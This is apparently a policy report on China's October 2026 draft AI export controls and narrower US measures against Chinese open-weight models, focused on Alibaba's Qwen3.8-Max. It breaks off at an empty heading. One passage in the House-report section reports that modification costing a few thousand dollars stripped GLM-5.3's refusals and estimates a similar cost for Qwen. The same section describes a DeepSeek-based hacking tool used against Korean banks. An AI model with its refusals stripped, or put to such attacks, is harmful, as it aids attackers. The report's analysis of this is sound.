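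Chinese guidance on open weights is more specific but not binding. On 14 September, a month after Alibaba's release, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 3.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about a model's risks and state which uses they prohibit. Alibaba's model card does not discuss the risks of misuse.

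Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the voluntary *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0* in July, before Alibaba released the Qwen3.8-Max weights. It sets "red lines" for outcomes that developers must prevent and "yellow lines" as early warnings. They cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over AI. But many of its measures assume that the developer can still check users, filter requests and withdraw the model. The November framework by Tse and colleagues adapts it to open weights, but it came too late for Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3. Alibaba is not among its contributors.

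## July to November 2026: China weighs limits on exporting its models and chip technology

On 16 October 2026, nine weeks after Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Under their draft, a Chinese company would need a licence to send a model as large as Qwen3.8-Max abroad. But the draft exempts models that are already public, and licences for future open-weight releases would be nearly automatic.

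Officials had been discussing such limits with Chinese companies, including Alibaba, since at least June. Alibaba released the Qwen3.8-Max weights during these talks, so the release is some evidence of how strict Beijing meant to be.

### What the press reported in July

Reuters reported on 7 July that Chinese authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they discussed possible limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some unreleased ones. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) adds that the commerce ministry, MOFCOM, led the meetings, which covered both closed and open-weight models. Officials and companies also discussed treating leaks or theft of the technology as a national security offence and restricting who could fund Chinese AI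 startups.

About two weeks later, the Financial Times reported proposals that also covered training data and chip designs. No comparable report seems to have appeared in August, when Alibaba published the Qwen3.8-Max weights, so anyone judging the release at the time had to rely on the July reports.

The newsletter Gradient Flow, in *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, stressed that the reports established little. The state planning agency had joined the talks, but nobody had decided anything or published a regulation. The newsletter advised companies that relied on a Chinese open-weight model to keep a backup supplier, and expected the first real sign of a change to be how the big Chinese developers released their next models.

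In October, Chinese sources confirmed part of the story. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天) that officials had begun preparing the draft in the first half of the year and had consulted research institutes, industry associations and leading companies. Two lawyers who took part said that officials kept adjusting the technical criteria over several months to match developments in the industry. Yuyuan Tantian did not name Alibaba among the companies consulted or mention tougher penalties or limits on funding.

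### Who proposed the tiers

The most drastic idea discussed that summer was to sort models into tiers. Developers would only have to register basic tools, stronger models would need a security review, and the most capable models could not be released abroad. Such a rule might have stopped Alibaba from publishing Qwen3.8-Max.

It is unclear whether officials ever proposed this. In *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls on China, lists a version of the tiers among MOFCOM's proposals, with simple licensing for weaker models and closer control and monitoring for stronger ones. Gradient Flow instead mentions a single unofficial proposal, from a roundtable of legal scholars. Both accounts may be partly right if officials discussed an idea that scholars had suggested.

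The October draft makes it less likely that MOFCOM had decided to keep the best models in China. Under the draft, a model's general ability can place it in the restricted group but not in the prohibited one. The draft sorts technologies into free, restricted and prohibited groups, but China's export catalogue has long distinguished restrictions from prohibitions. If officials once favoured a ban on releasing the best models abroad, they had dropped it by October.

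### Why Beijing might want controls

MOFCOM's spokesperson explained the draft in a question-and-answer text published by CCTV News (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The spokesperson first cited security, saying that AI that writes and modifies malicious code by itself could help attackers break into power networks, military systems or government computers. The ministry feared that terrorists or criminals might get hold of it.

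This fear was probably real. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic's Mythos models had worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to develop their own versions. FDD reports that Chinese security firms with links to the state called for "Mythos-class" models. Beijing therefore seems to have wanted Chinese companies to build models that are good at hacking, while keeping the technology away from its enemies. But security concerns explain only a few of the 23 entries, and they are hard to reconcile with making it easy to publish weights that any attacker can download.

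Fear of losing technology explains more of the draft. In the Chinese magazine South Reviews, Rong (荣, 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*) traces this concern to Manus, a Chinese startup whose AI agent attracted wide attention in spring 2025. That summer Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December the American company Meta announced that it would buy the startup for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks, and in April 2026 the state planning agency's investment review office prohibited the purchase. Manus announced in August that it had called off the sale and would stay independent.

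The government had to stop that deal after the buyer announced it. The October measures require a company to register earlier, because they count a change from Chinese to foreign control as an export. Rong connects the measures with new State Council rules on outbound investment from 1 July. Rong says the investment rules control what companies do with their staff and shares, while the export catalogue defines which technologies the state wants to protect.

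In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, said that some countries restrict China's research while pressing its companies to hand over technology. He said the catalogue can prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's best work. Global Times is a state newspaper, and the article quotes no critic of the draft.

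The evidence for retaliation against the United States is weaker. MOFCOM said it was not targeting any country, but it would have said this even if it were retaliating. The timing fits retaliation poorly because in September the two governments had agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start talks on AI. They had also set up a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced models, according to AsiaOne. The trade expert Wendy Cutler nevertheless saw the draft as a sign that the truce was fragile, and warned in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) that Washington might respond with its own restrictions.

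The draft also would not do much immediate harm to American companies. They could still use Chinese models over the internet or download public ones, and few depend on Chinese AI chip designs.

Rong also describes the list as a bargaining chip for international negotiations on AI. This is a commentator's interpretation, but the draft would make such use possible. Once open-weight releases need a licence, even an automatic one, MOFCOM could make the licences harder to get without creating a new system. A trade dispute could then hurt American companies that build on Chinese models.

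### Supporting openness while planning controls

Chinese leaders spoke in favour of open AI throughout these months. Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in July, the same week as Alibaba's preview. Chinese developers reportedly said at the time that they felt no pressure to close their models, although a company in talks with its regulator had little reason to say otherwise in public.

MOFCOM gives "encouraging open source" as its second reason for designing the controls as it did. It also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, if the exports support joint training, shared technology or common rules. Openness helps China win users and allies abroad, so Beijing has a reason not to restrict downloads even if it wants to stop a foreign company from buying the team that built the model.

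Yuyuan Tantian also argues that publishing weights helps safety research. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer. With the weights, universities and governments that could never train such a model can still look for its dangers and build safety tools. In the account's view, the United States instead assumes that AI is safe only if a few companies control it.

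The argument is right about testing, as CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 showed, but finding a danger doesn't remove it from the copies people already have. MOFCOM itself warns about malicious groups getting hold of hacking technology, and open weights make that easier.

Two of the three companies that Reuters named as participants in the talks released the weights of leading models while officials were considering whether to restrict foreign access to such models. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and announced its open release 12 days after the Reuters report, then published the weights in August. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 later that month, after its two-week safety delay.

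Neither company is likely to have done this against a clear instruction from MOFCOM. Both depend on the government's goodwill, and a regulator already meeting them could easily have asked them to wait. The releases suggest that officials had no objection or had not agreed on one, but they are not evidence that Beijing ordered or encouraged them.

Forkast suggested that Alibaba wanted to publish the weights before any rules took effect. The draft makes this a little more plausible, because the draft rules exempt technology that is already public, and Alibaba might have seen an early version. There is still no direct evidence that this was Alibaba's motive.

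### What the October draft lists

The draft would add 40 entries to a catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. Of the new entries, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The draft would prohibit exports under 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26. MOFCOM has revised the catalogue several times since 2001.

The main AI entries, as MOFCOM, Rong and Global Times describe them, are:

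| | Export prohibited | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data", and the core technology of very large or highly ranked models |
| Agents | High-performance agents made mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Agents above certain levels of planning, teamwork or tool use |
| Hacking | AI-driven creation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |
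| Chips | – | Design technology for advanced processors, flash storage and memory |
| Computing clusters | – | Technology for linking and managing clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips |

"Core data" and "important data" are legal categories for information that matters to China's national security, with core data the more sensitive. Size is irrelevant for models trained on either kind, so even a small model trained on core data could not be exported.

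Any other model requires a licence if it was trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the top ten in the world in ability.

The first threshold is the same as the one the US government chose in January 2025 for controlling the weights of closed models. Qwen3.8-Max probably falls well below it. If Alibaba used as much training text as it did for its 2025 models, the training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

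The two-trillion-parameter threshold is easy to check but a poor measure of danger. Qwen3.8-Max exceeds it even though it uses only 4% of its parameters at a time and appears to be rather weak at building exploits. GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking but falls below the threshold, because it shares its base model with the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. A developer could also deliberately keep a model just under the threshold.

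The top-ten condition would catch many of the strong models that the size limit misses, probably including GLM-5.3 at its launch. But rankings differ; in August, Artificial Analysis put Qwen3.8-Max fifth and Vals AI put it tenth. A model in the top ten when a company applies for a licence may also have dropped out a few months later. MOFCOM says it will remove outdated technology from the catalogue, but rankings can change much faster than ministries usually revise lists.

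The thresholds for agents are more detailed. According to Rong, the technology needs a licence if an agent can break a job into at least 20 steps with sufficient accuracy and at least 90% of the steps succeed. Other entries cover systems in which at least 60 agents work together or an agent can reliably choose among at least 200 outside tools. Rong thinks these criteria could affect the office agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai if the companies transferred them abroad or installed them on foreign customers' machines.

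The chip entries are broader and include designs for chips made on processes of 14 nanometres or smaller, a level leading foreign chipmakers reached about a decade ago, and for chips that stack or join several pieces of silicon. Chinese chip designers such as Huawei's HiSilicon could still sell finished chips abroad, but they could not freely sell the designs or contribute them to a foreign joint venture. Sending a design to a foreign factory for production would also count as an export, but it would qualify for an automatic licence. Without that licence, the rule might prevent Chinese designers from using foreign factories.

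A Chinese company would need a licence to sell a complete 10,000-chip computing centre to a customer in the Gulf or South-East Asia, or to sell the source code of the software that manages such a centre. Companies that build and run their own centres abroad would again get simpler treatment.

### Which ways of offering a model count as exports

MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Serving a foreign customer from a Chinese company's computers does not meet this test, because the customer receives only the model's answers.

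| How a foreigner gets to use a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app, online software or an API (a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the model) | Not an export |
| Through a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export |
| From the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence or similar relief |
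| From the customer's own servers abroad | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| By downloading weights that the company publishes for the first time | Export, with an automatic licence or similar relief |
| By downloading weights that were already public | Outside the controls |

MOFCOM would control the transfer of the model itself but would not restrict foreigners from sending requests to it. This suits Alibaba, which earns money by selling access from its own cloud. Washington's June order to Anthropic took almost the opposite approach, requiring a licence before foreigners could even send requests to the company's models.

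The rule would also require Alibaba to get an ordinary licence to install a closed model for one bank in Singapore, but only an automatic licence to publish the same model's weights worldwide. Publishing the weights would pose the greater risk of misuse, so the rule makes more sense if MOFCOM wants to know who is acquiring valuable closed technology and also wants Chinese open-weight models to spread.

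MOFCOM says automatic licences would basically let companies export as soon as they file. Caixin (财新网, *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术*, 2026) also emphasised that future open releases could use them. But a developer would still have to tell the ministry before a release, and the ministry could then ask it to wait.

The relief probably does not extend to prohibited technology. Liu Hongmei, one of the lawyers quoted by Yuyuan Tantian, says that companies may apply for a licence to export restricted technology but cannot export prohibited technology at all. The rules for a general model that is very good at hacking therefore depend on how officials classify it. Its developer can publish it with an automatic licence if they see it as a tool for finding flaws, but may not be able to publish it if they decide that it contains technology for generating malicious code. MOFCOM's explanation does not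 settle how officials would classify GLM-5.3, and the problem could be more acute for its successors.

### Registration before the final rules

The draft controls had no immediate legal force, but a temporary registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement. The notice from MOFCOM (商务部, 2026) requires companies to register on the ministry's website before exporting any technology on the draft list. The requirement also covers exports already under way and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

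A company must register if it sells ownership of the technology to a foreigner, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and MOFCOM can add other cases. The company must state the recipient, destination country, purpose and expected price. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, which may be difficult when a criterion is as vague as a world ranking.

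Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics said export controls do not usually mean an export ban, according to China Money Network. The trade lawyer Ting Peng thought the registration requirement could also affect cross-border investments and takeovers, which fits the Manus explanation.

The notice's list of cases does not include publishing weights, but publishing them could count as licensing technology for use abroad, because an open licence lets foreigners use the model. The first registrations suggest that companies understand it this way. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then published models and licensed them abroad. MiniMax's registration covered some recent models and some unreleased ones, according to the financial news service Cailianshe (财联社, *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心*, 2026).

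Some English-language reports made this sound like official permission. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), from The Next Web, quotes the post as saying that the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese text says only that they completed the registration, the open release and the licensing. The notice calls for registration and does not mention approval. Neither company immediately confirmed the report when Reuters asked, and The Next Web had not verified it. The account also had an interest in showing that the system worked, since it was responding to claims that China was about to close itself off.

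A founder of a Chinese AI startup told Cailianshe that small companies had avoided some foreign business to be safe because the old rules were so vague. A clear procedure could make exporting easier for them. Two leading developers completed the procedure in under a week, but their cases don't show how MOFCOM would treat a small company or a politically awkward model.

The public could comment until 15 November. By early December, MOFCOM appeared not to have published a final catalogue, so the 23 entries were still a proposal and the registration duty continued.

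### Two Qwen models under the draft

Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, so its core technology would fall into the restricted group on size alone. Rong lists it with Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as models above the two-trillion-parameter threshold. However, technology that is already public is exempt, and Alibaba published the weights in August. Rong concludes that the new rules would not restrict the open version in practice. People abroad can continue to download, run and modify it. ERNIE 5.0 does not qualify for the exemption because it is closed.

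The exemption presumably covers only what Alibaba has published, not the training data or the hosted version with its September update. Alibaba could sell access to the hosted version from China without a licence, and would probably get an automatic licence to run it in its own data centres abroad. Alibaba would need an ordinary licence to install it on a foreign customer's servers.

Suppose the draft becomes law unchanged, and in 2027 Alibaba trains another model of 2.4 trillion parameters and wants to publish the weights. It would first have to check the training data, because it could not export a model trained on any of China's core data. It would then have to confirm that the model contained no prohibited hacking technology. If the model passed both checks, it would still be restricted because of its size, so Alibaba would have to apply for a licence, which it would receive almost at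 once if MOFCOM kept its promise. Once published, the weights would be outside the controls, like those of Qwen3.8-Max.

If Alibaba published that model before the final catalogue took effect, it would have to register the release instead of applying for a licence. A much smaller model, such as a successor to Qwen3.8-27B, would probably need neither registration nor a licence, unless Alibaba had trained it on sensitive data or it reached the world's top ten.

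Alibaba faced a very similar choice in November with Qwen4-Max, a model of the same size that it launched the day after the comment period ended. The draft rules do little to explain why Alibaba kept the weights closed. DeepSeek and MiniMax had reportedly registered open releases within a week, and the proposed final rules provided for automatic licences. Officials may have advised Alibaba privately, but commercial reasons explain the decision better than the published rules do.

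## September to December 2026: narrower US measures against Chinese models

After dropping the idea of harsh general restrictions in August, the US government took narrower steps against Chinese AI. By early December 2026 it had removed the developer DeepSeek from civilian agencies, changed the terms on which agencies buy AI, and begun requiring licences for advanced chips in some foreign data centres. None of these measures appears to name Alibaba or Qwen3.8-Max, though two could affect the company.

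| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Bearing on Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of DeepSeek products from civilian agencies | In force | None directly |
| New contract clause for government purchases of AI | In force | Could discourage contractors from supplying products built on Qwen |
| Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force | Could limit the computing power Alibaba rents abroad |
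| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion | Would expose American companies that use Qwen |
| Recommendations of two House committees | Not law | Would cover Qwen along with other Chinese models |

### Xi's visit and the government's own Qwen tool

People in the industry had expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's visit, and they were mostly right. The White House held an arrival ceremony for him on 24 September. Two weeks earlier, the NSA, FBI and CISA had issued an advisory accusing Alibaba and five other developers of distillation, but it imposed no restrictions.

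The two governments agreed that month to start talks on AI. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) urged Washington to make good use of this "AI dialogue mechanism", according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). It is unclear whether Xi and Trump discussed open-weight models, and the visit appears to have produced no agreement on publishing weights.

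Eight days before the ceremony, the US government was found to be using an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026) reports that a search tool on the website of the Federal Register, where agencies publish rules and notices, ran on Qwen. The National Archives, which runs the site, offered the tool for browsing public comments on proposed regulations. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix, the tool disappeared on 16 September, around the time people began posting about it on social media. AI experts thought it had probably posed no risk to national security.

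That seems right, since the comments were already public. But the episode shows how easily a Chinese model can enter a government system without senior officials noticing. The reports do not specify which Qwen model the site used or when the National Archives installed it.

### The order against DeepSeek

On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they already had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the order gives its original release date as 24 July, and Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026) also dates it to July. The administration had therefore adopted the restriction at the height of the debate over Kimi K3, three months before the public learned of it.

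DHS used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law created a council that uses public and non-public information to review suppliers who may threaten national security. If the council recommends excluding a supplier, DHS decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) says a company has few ways to challenge an order.

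The DeepSeek order also covers products that other companies have built on DeepSeek's models, such as an American chatbot that runs on one. It does not cover agencies' national security systems, and private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

Agencies had 60 days to request an exception and needed a compelling reason, such as harm to an essential task. The notice does not give a start date for the 60 days. If they ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public.

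Most of the dangers that DHS lists come from using DeepSeek's own service. The company's servers are in China, where the authorities have wide powers to inspect private companies' systems, and the service collects personal information. DHS also cites research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. None of this applies to a copy of the weights on an American server. DHS writes only that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The evidence for banning third-party products is therefore much weaker than the evidence for banning DeepSeek's app.

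The order applies to DeepSeek and its affiliates but not to Qwen, so an agency could replace a DeepSeek model with Qwen3.8-Max without violating the order. The order would also have allowed the Federal Register's search tool. But much of DHS's reasoning would also apply to Alibaba's cloud service in China, and the council could recommend a similar order against Alibaba. No such recommendation appears to be public.

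China's foreign ministry and MOFCOM objected to the order within about a day of its publication. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that MOFCOM called the order discriminatory and accused Washington of ignoring what the two leaders had agreed. Much as it had in July, MOFCOM promised "all necessary measures" if the United States caused substantive harm, but it announced none.

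The telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua told Zhang that Washington was trying to raise the cost and political risk of using Chinese models through purchasing bans, supply-chain rules and congressional investigations. Ma thought this could keep the models out of federal agencies but not stop their wider adoption. Zhang quotes nobody who disagrees, but the measures Washington took later that autumn fit Ma's description fairly well.

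### New terms for government contracts

A less noticed rule may matter more to Alibaba. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, issued a contract clause for AI that took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that contractors must pass on certain foreign-control requirements to their AI suppliers. The clause exempts fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data, but not models released only as weights.

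Qwen3.8-Max does not qualify for the exemption because Alibaba has not disclosed its training data. This gives contractors that want to sell the government a Qwen-based product a reason to choose another model, though it does not ban Qwen.

The contractor's obligations if it chose Qwen anyway are less clear. The clause passes requirements down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and Alibaba handles none when the model runs on an American company's servers. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued over the summer that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA seems to have accepted part of this argument while still treating open-weight models less favourably than fully open ones.

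The clause also does not cover most of what worried Senator Cotton in July. It applies when the government buys AI, but generally not when a contractor uses AI internally. It would therefore usually not apply to a company that writes government software with a programming tool based on a Chinese model, unless the official in charge of the contract decided otherwise.

### A plan to make companies disclose Chinese models

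In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people described the plan as a way to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing, according to the story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It was unclear whether the idea had much support in the administration or would lead to a formal rule. The White House and the Treasury did not comment.

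The main example was Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. Airbnb responded that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it used only a few Chinese ones, all through American service providers. A year earlier, its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Airbnb may have reduced its reliance on Qwen since then, or Chesky may have been thinking mainly of customer service. A disclosure rule that required companies only to name their models would not show which explanation is right.

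Officials would also have to decide when a modified model still counts as Chinese. Thomson Reuters uses a version of Qwen that it says it has "substantially retrained". If companies could avoid disclosure by retraining a model, the rule would miss many of the most important uses. Otherwise, they would have to trace the origins of every model they bought, including those inside other companies' products.

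The plan would partly duplicate Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max licence, which already requires very large products to credit the model. It would add more for Alibaba's smaller models, such as Qwen3.8-27B, whose standard licence has no such rule.

Disclosure might embarrass some companies into switching, and it would help customers who object to Chinese models. It would not stop an attacker who has a copy of the weights. It could also help Alibaba, since a public list of well-known American companies using Qwen might reassure others that it works well.

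### How the House committees investigated

On 20 November two Republican House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

The chairmen had begun their investigation on 29 April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) listed Alibaba among the developers of concern, along with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In July the chairmen added the food delivery company DoorDash to the investigation. The three companies gave the committees briefings and documents, including internal evaluations of models. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted frontier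 developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics.

Some of this material is more useful than anything outsiders had before, because companies rarely explain which models they run. But the chairmen had reached one of their main conclusions before they collected the material. They had already described the "large-scale theft" of American capabilities, and the redistribution of those capabilities as open-weight models, in their April letter to Airbnb (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Some of the frontier developers they consulted also compete with Chinese developers.

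### The five findings

The chairmen first conclude that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. There is strong evidence that it is hard to track. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash reported 25 families of Chinese models in uses that each cost at least $5,000 in computing.

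The evidence for wide use is less direct. The chairmen call their three companies illustrative, and they picked them partly because the companies were already known to use Chinese models. They also say Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model website over a year, but some of those downloads may have come from automated systems or students rather than companies. Zhang cites somewhat better evidence from CNBC, which found that Chinese models had processed more than 30% of the tokens that American companies sent through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, in every week since early February. Companies that use such a marketplace are probably more willing than most to switch models for a lower price, so the share across the whole economy is likely to be smaller.

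The chairmen's second finding is that companies adopt these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no equally attractive open-weight alternative. They cite a ranking in which the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. This is probably the least disputed finding. The chairmen had conceded the same advantages in July, in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). The finding also supports the companies that opposed a ban, which had argued that they lacked good substitutes.

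Third, the chairmen write that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They rely on the September advisory, in which the agencies accused the six developers of extracting billions of tokens. The advisory supports the claim that Alibaba and others distilled American models, but no one has yet published a measurement of how much distillation improved Qwen. The chairmen also cite a Forbes report that American data companies earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese developers. If that is right, some of the progress came from data that the developers bought.

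Fourth, they describe open-weight releases as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make the world dependent, and argue that Beijing has begun to exploit that dependence. In the foreword to the report, posted by the House Homeland Security Committee, they cite a government directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". As evidence that Beijing has begun to exploit the dependence, they point to new licences that require large commercial users to negotiate, and to reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access.

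Alibaba's behaviour fits part of this argument. Its licence for Qwen3.8-Max has such a clause, and it kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed. But a company seeking profit would do the same without instructions from Beijing. China's October draft, which offers near-automatic licences for open-weight releases, also suggests that officials want the models to keep spreading and are in no hurry to cut off foreigners.

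In the fifth finding, on security, the chairmen argue that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that ordinary tests may miss some differences in how these models behave. They rely heavily on the example of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose refusal rate for dangerous requests reportedly fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after modification that cost an estimated $4,400. If the cost rose in proportion to parameter count, doing the same to Qwen3.8-Max would cost about $14,000. The estimate is crude because nobody has published a refusal rate for Alibaba's model, but it suggests that the cost would not stop an organised criminal group.

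The chairmen also write that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. Their example hardly supports this, because it compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which appeared about five months earlier. In July, UK AISI had already estimated the lag at four to seven months. By September, Anthropic also had a stronger model, Mythos 5, which scored far above GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench.

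In a more worrying case, an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea in late September and early October. According to public reports the chairmen cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This looks like real damage done with Chinese AI, and the July debate had mostly lacked such examples. However, the case provides little evidence about Qwen3.8-Max, and it is evidence about open weights only if the attacker ran a downloaded copy of the DeepSeek model.

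### What the report says about Alibaba

Most of what the committees learned about Alibaba came from Airbnb, which runs customised Qwen models on American service providers' machines. Each day, one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb had never paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. In the part of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees do not allege that any of the three companies broke the law.

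Neither Bot Mutiny nor Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, mentions Qwen3.8-Max when describing the report. Chesky spoke about relying on Qwen ten months before Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, so Airbnb must have started with an older model. The report's table of contents includes an annex on Z.ai (listed as Zhipu) and China's military cyber force, but no similar annex on Alibaba. The report also has a classified annex, which could cover Alibaba.

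Like the law professor Chinmayi Sharma, the chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, but they argue that models could be even harder to replace because companies can rename them and build them into other products. DoorDash, however, told the committees that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system might take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. A hidden model may be harder to find than a radio mast, but once a company has found it, replacing it is usually much easier.

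### The recommendations

The report's 12 recommendations fall into five groups: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, penalising illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees also examined whether American strategy on open-weight models does enough to keep companies from having to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

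The committees want a standard for recording where a model comes from, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. These would make the disclosure plan more workable, because a company like Airbnb could look up which models its suppliers had used. They would also help an agency discover that its search tool ran on Qwen.

The harshest proposal would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Unlike the DeepSeek order, it would cover Qwen3.8-Max. It would also apply to some private companies that sell nothing to the government, such as power and water suppliers. Airbnb and most other Qwen users could keep using it.

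Like other limits on American users, such a ban would not stop criminals from using the same models to attack a power company. The recommendations on threat information and defences address that danger more directly, and they are the longest of the five groups. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies would ignore security to cut costs, which is an argument for binding rules. But the committees' report only made proposals and did not itself change the law.

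### Chips in foreign data centres

Chinese developers had been able to rent computing power abroad and so use Nvidia chips without importing them. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

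The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. Moonshot would know how much it depends on foreign data centres, but the estimate describes the worst case.

Alibaba's next flagship model could also be delayed. The company launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, 105 days after Qwen3.8-Max. At the same pace, the next one would arrive around the start of March 2027. If the interval doubled, as Moonshot fears its own will, it would arrive in mid-June.

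A doubling seems less likely for Alibaba, which has its own large cloud business. The time needed for a training run is roughly

time = training operations / (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second).

Qwen3.8-Max's size and Alibaba's earlier training data suggest that training the model took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A good Nvidia chip from 2022 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice, so 10,000 chips like it could do the work in about 58 days. Alibaba can probably find that many without the affected data centres. But it also needs computing for experiments, further training and serving customers, so losing foreign capacity could still force it to choose between these uses.

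The rule may also do little to reduce the number of open-weight models. Alibaba kept its latest flagship closed and planned to publish the small and medium-sized models in the series, which need less computing power to train. A chip shortage could therefore delay the closed model while Alibaba continued to release the open ones.

Anthropic also took new measures against distillation in October, according to China Tech Bite's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). If they work, they could stop Alibaba from training its next models on new answers from Claude, but they came too late to affect Qwen3.8-Max.

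### US law in early December

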